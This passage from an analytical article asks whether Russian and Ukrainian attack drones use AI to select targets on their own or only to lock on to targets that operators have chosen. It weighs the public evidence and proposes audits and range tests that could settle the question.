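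That last argument is the strongest, but "works" may only mean that a recognizer is worth its price to an army. Such a recognizer can still be unreliable on caged tanks or dangerous to civilian trucks.

### The case that it is mostly lock-on

In the best-documented systems, a person usually picks the target. Operators choose it for the Tyuvik, scout drones find it for the Lancet, and the Hornet's operator selects an object before the drone attacks. Semafor notes that AI has often been used only in the final stages of strikes that people planned. Lock-on also provides most of the immediate military benefit, because the main problem is losing the radio link near the target. Once an army has solved that problem, software that also chooses the vehicle adds much less benefit and creates a risk of hitting the army's own vehicles.

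The evidence that these systems select targets without a person comes from tests. The known targets include gas stations and fuel storage, which have fixed, mapped locations. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center estimates that automatic targeting works on fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with recognition that works well on modified vehicles.

For attack drones, the second case fits the public evidence better, at least for vehicles and up to October 2026. Its weak point is detection, because an operator who marks a truck on the screen may have noticed it only because software drew a box around it, and public descriptions of lock-on seldom say whether it did. Recognition could therefore be widely used to help operators while selection without a person remains rare.

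### Evidence that would decide between them

Ukraine could answer part of the question for Russian drones without a new trial. Its investigators have intact test drones with unencrypted software, so they could run the recovered network on labeled photographs of vehicles with and without cages and nets, and of types missing from its list. The results would show whether the network recognizes vehicles at all and how it handles modified and unlisted ones, but only for that version of the software.

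For drones in service, the best evidence would be a record of every launch in a given period, including the failures. It would need to show, for each launch, whether software flagged the object before the operator noticed it, who selected it, whether the link still worked at impact and what the drone hit. Suppose 300 of 1,000 launches hit a vehicle, operators had selected 290 of those vehicles, and software had flagged 200 of the 290 first. Then 10 hits would have involved target selection without a person, but software detection would have played a part in about 210. A summary that counted only "AI-assisted hits" would not separate these two groups.

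Radio silence near a target doesn't prove that a drone recognized the target on its own. A fiber-optic drone emits no radio signal even though a pilot is steering it, and a drone that has locked on to a target chosen by its pilot can fly the last stretch without a link. Silence is stronger evidence if it lasted the whole flight and the wreck has no antenna, modem or cable spool.

Errors could also help investigators judge these claims, if they see all of them. Software that selects targets on its own would probably sometimes attack objects that a person would rarely choose, such as old wrecks, sheds or piles of debris. A few videos of such attacks prove little, because operators also make mistakes and a target lock can slip, as the Lancet's did.

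The most direct test is for an outside organizer to park vehicles on a range, cover some of them, add civilian trucks and cut the link to the operator before the drone arrives. Ukraine could do something like this at its Iron Range, where manufacturers test new weapons with military specialists. The range hosted more than 550 tests in its first year, according to UNITED24 Media. If any of those tests involved recognition, an outsider could learn more from the number of vehicles present, found, missed and misidentified than from a compilation of strike videos.
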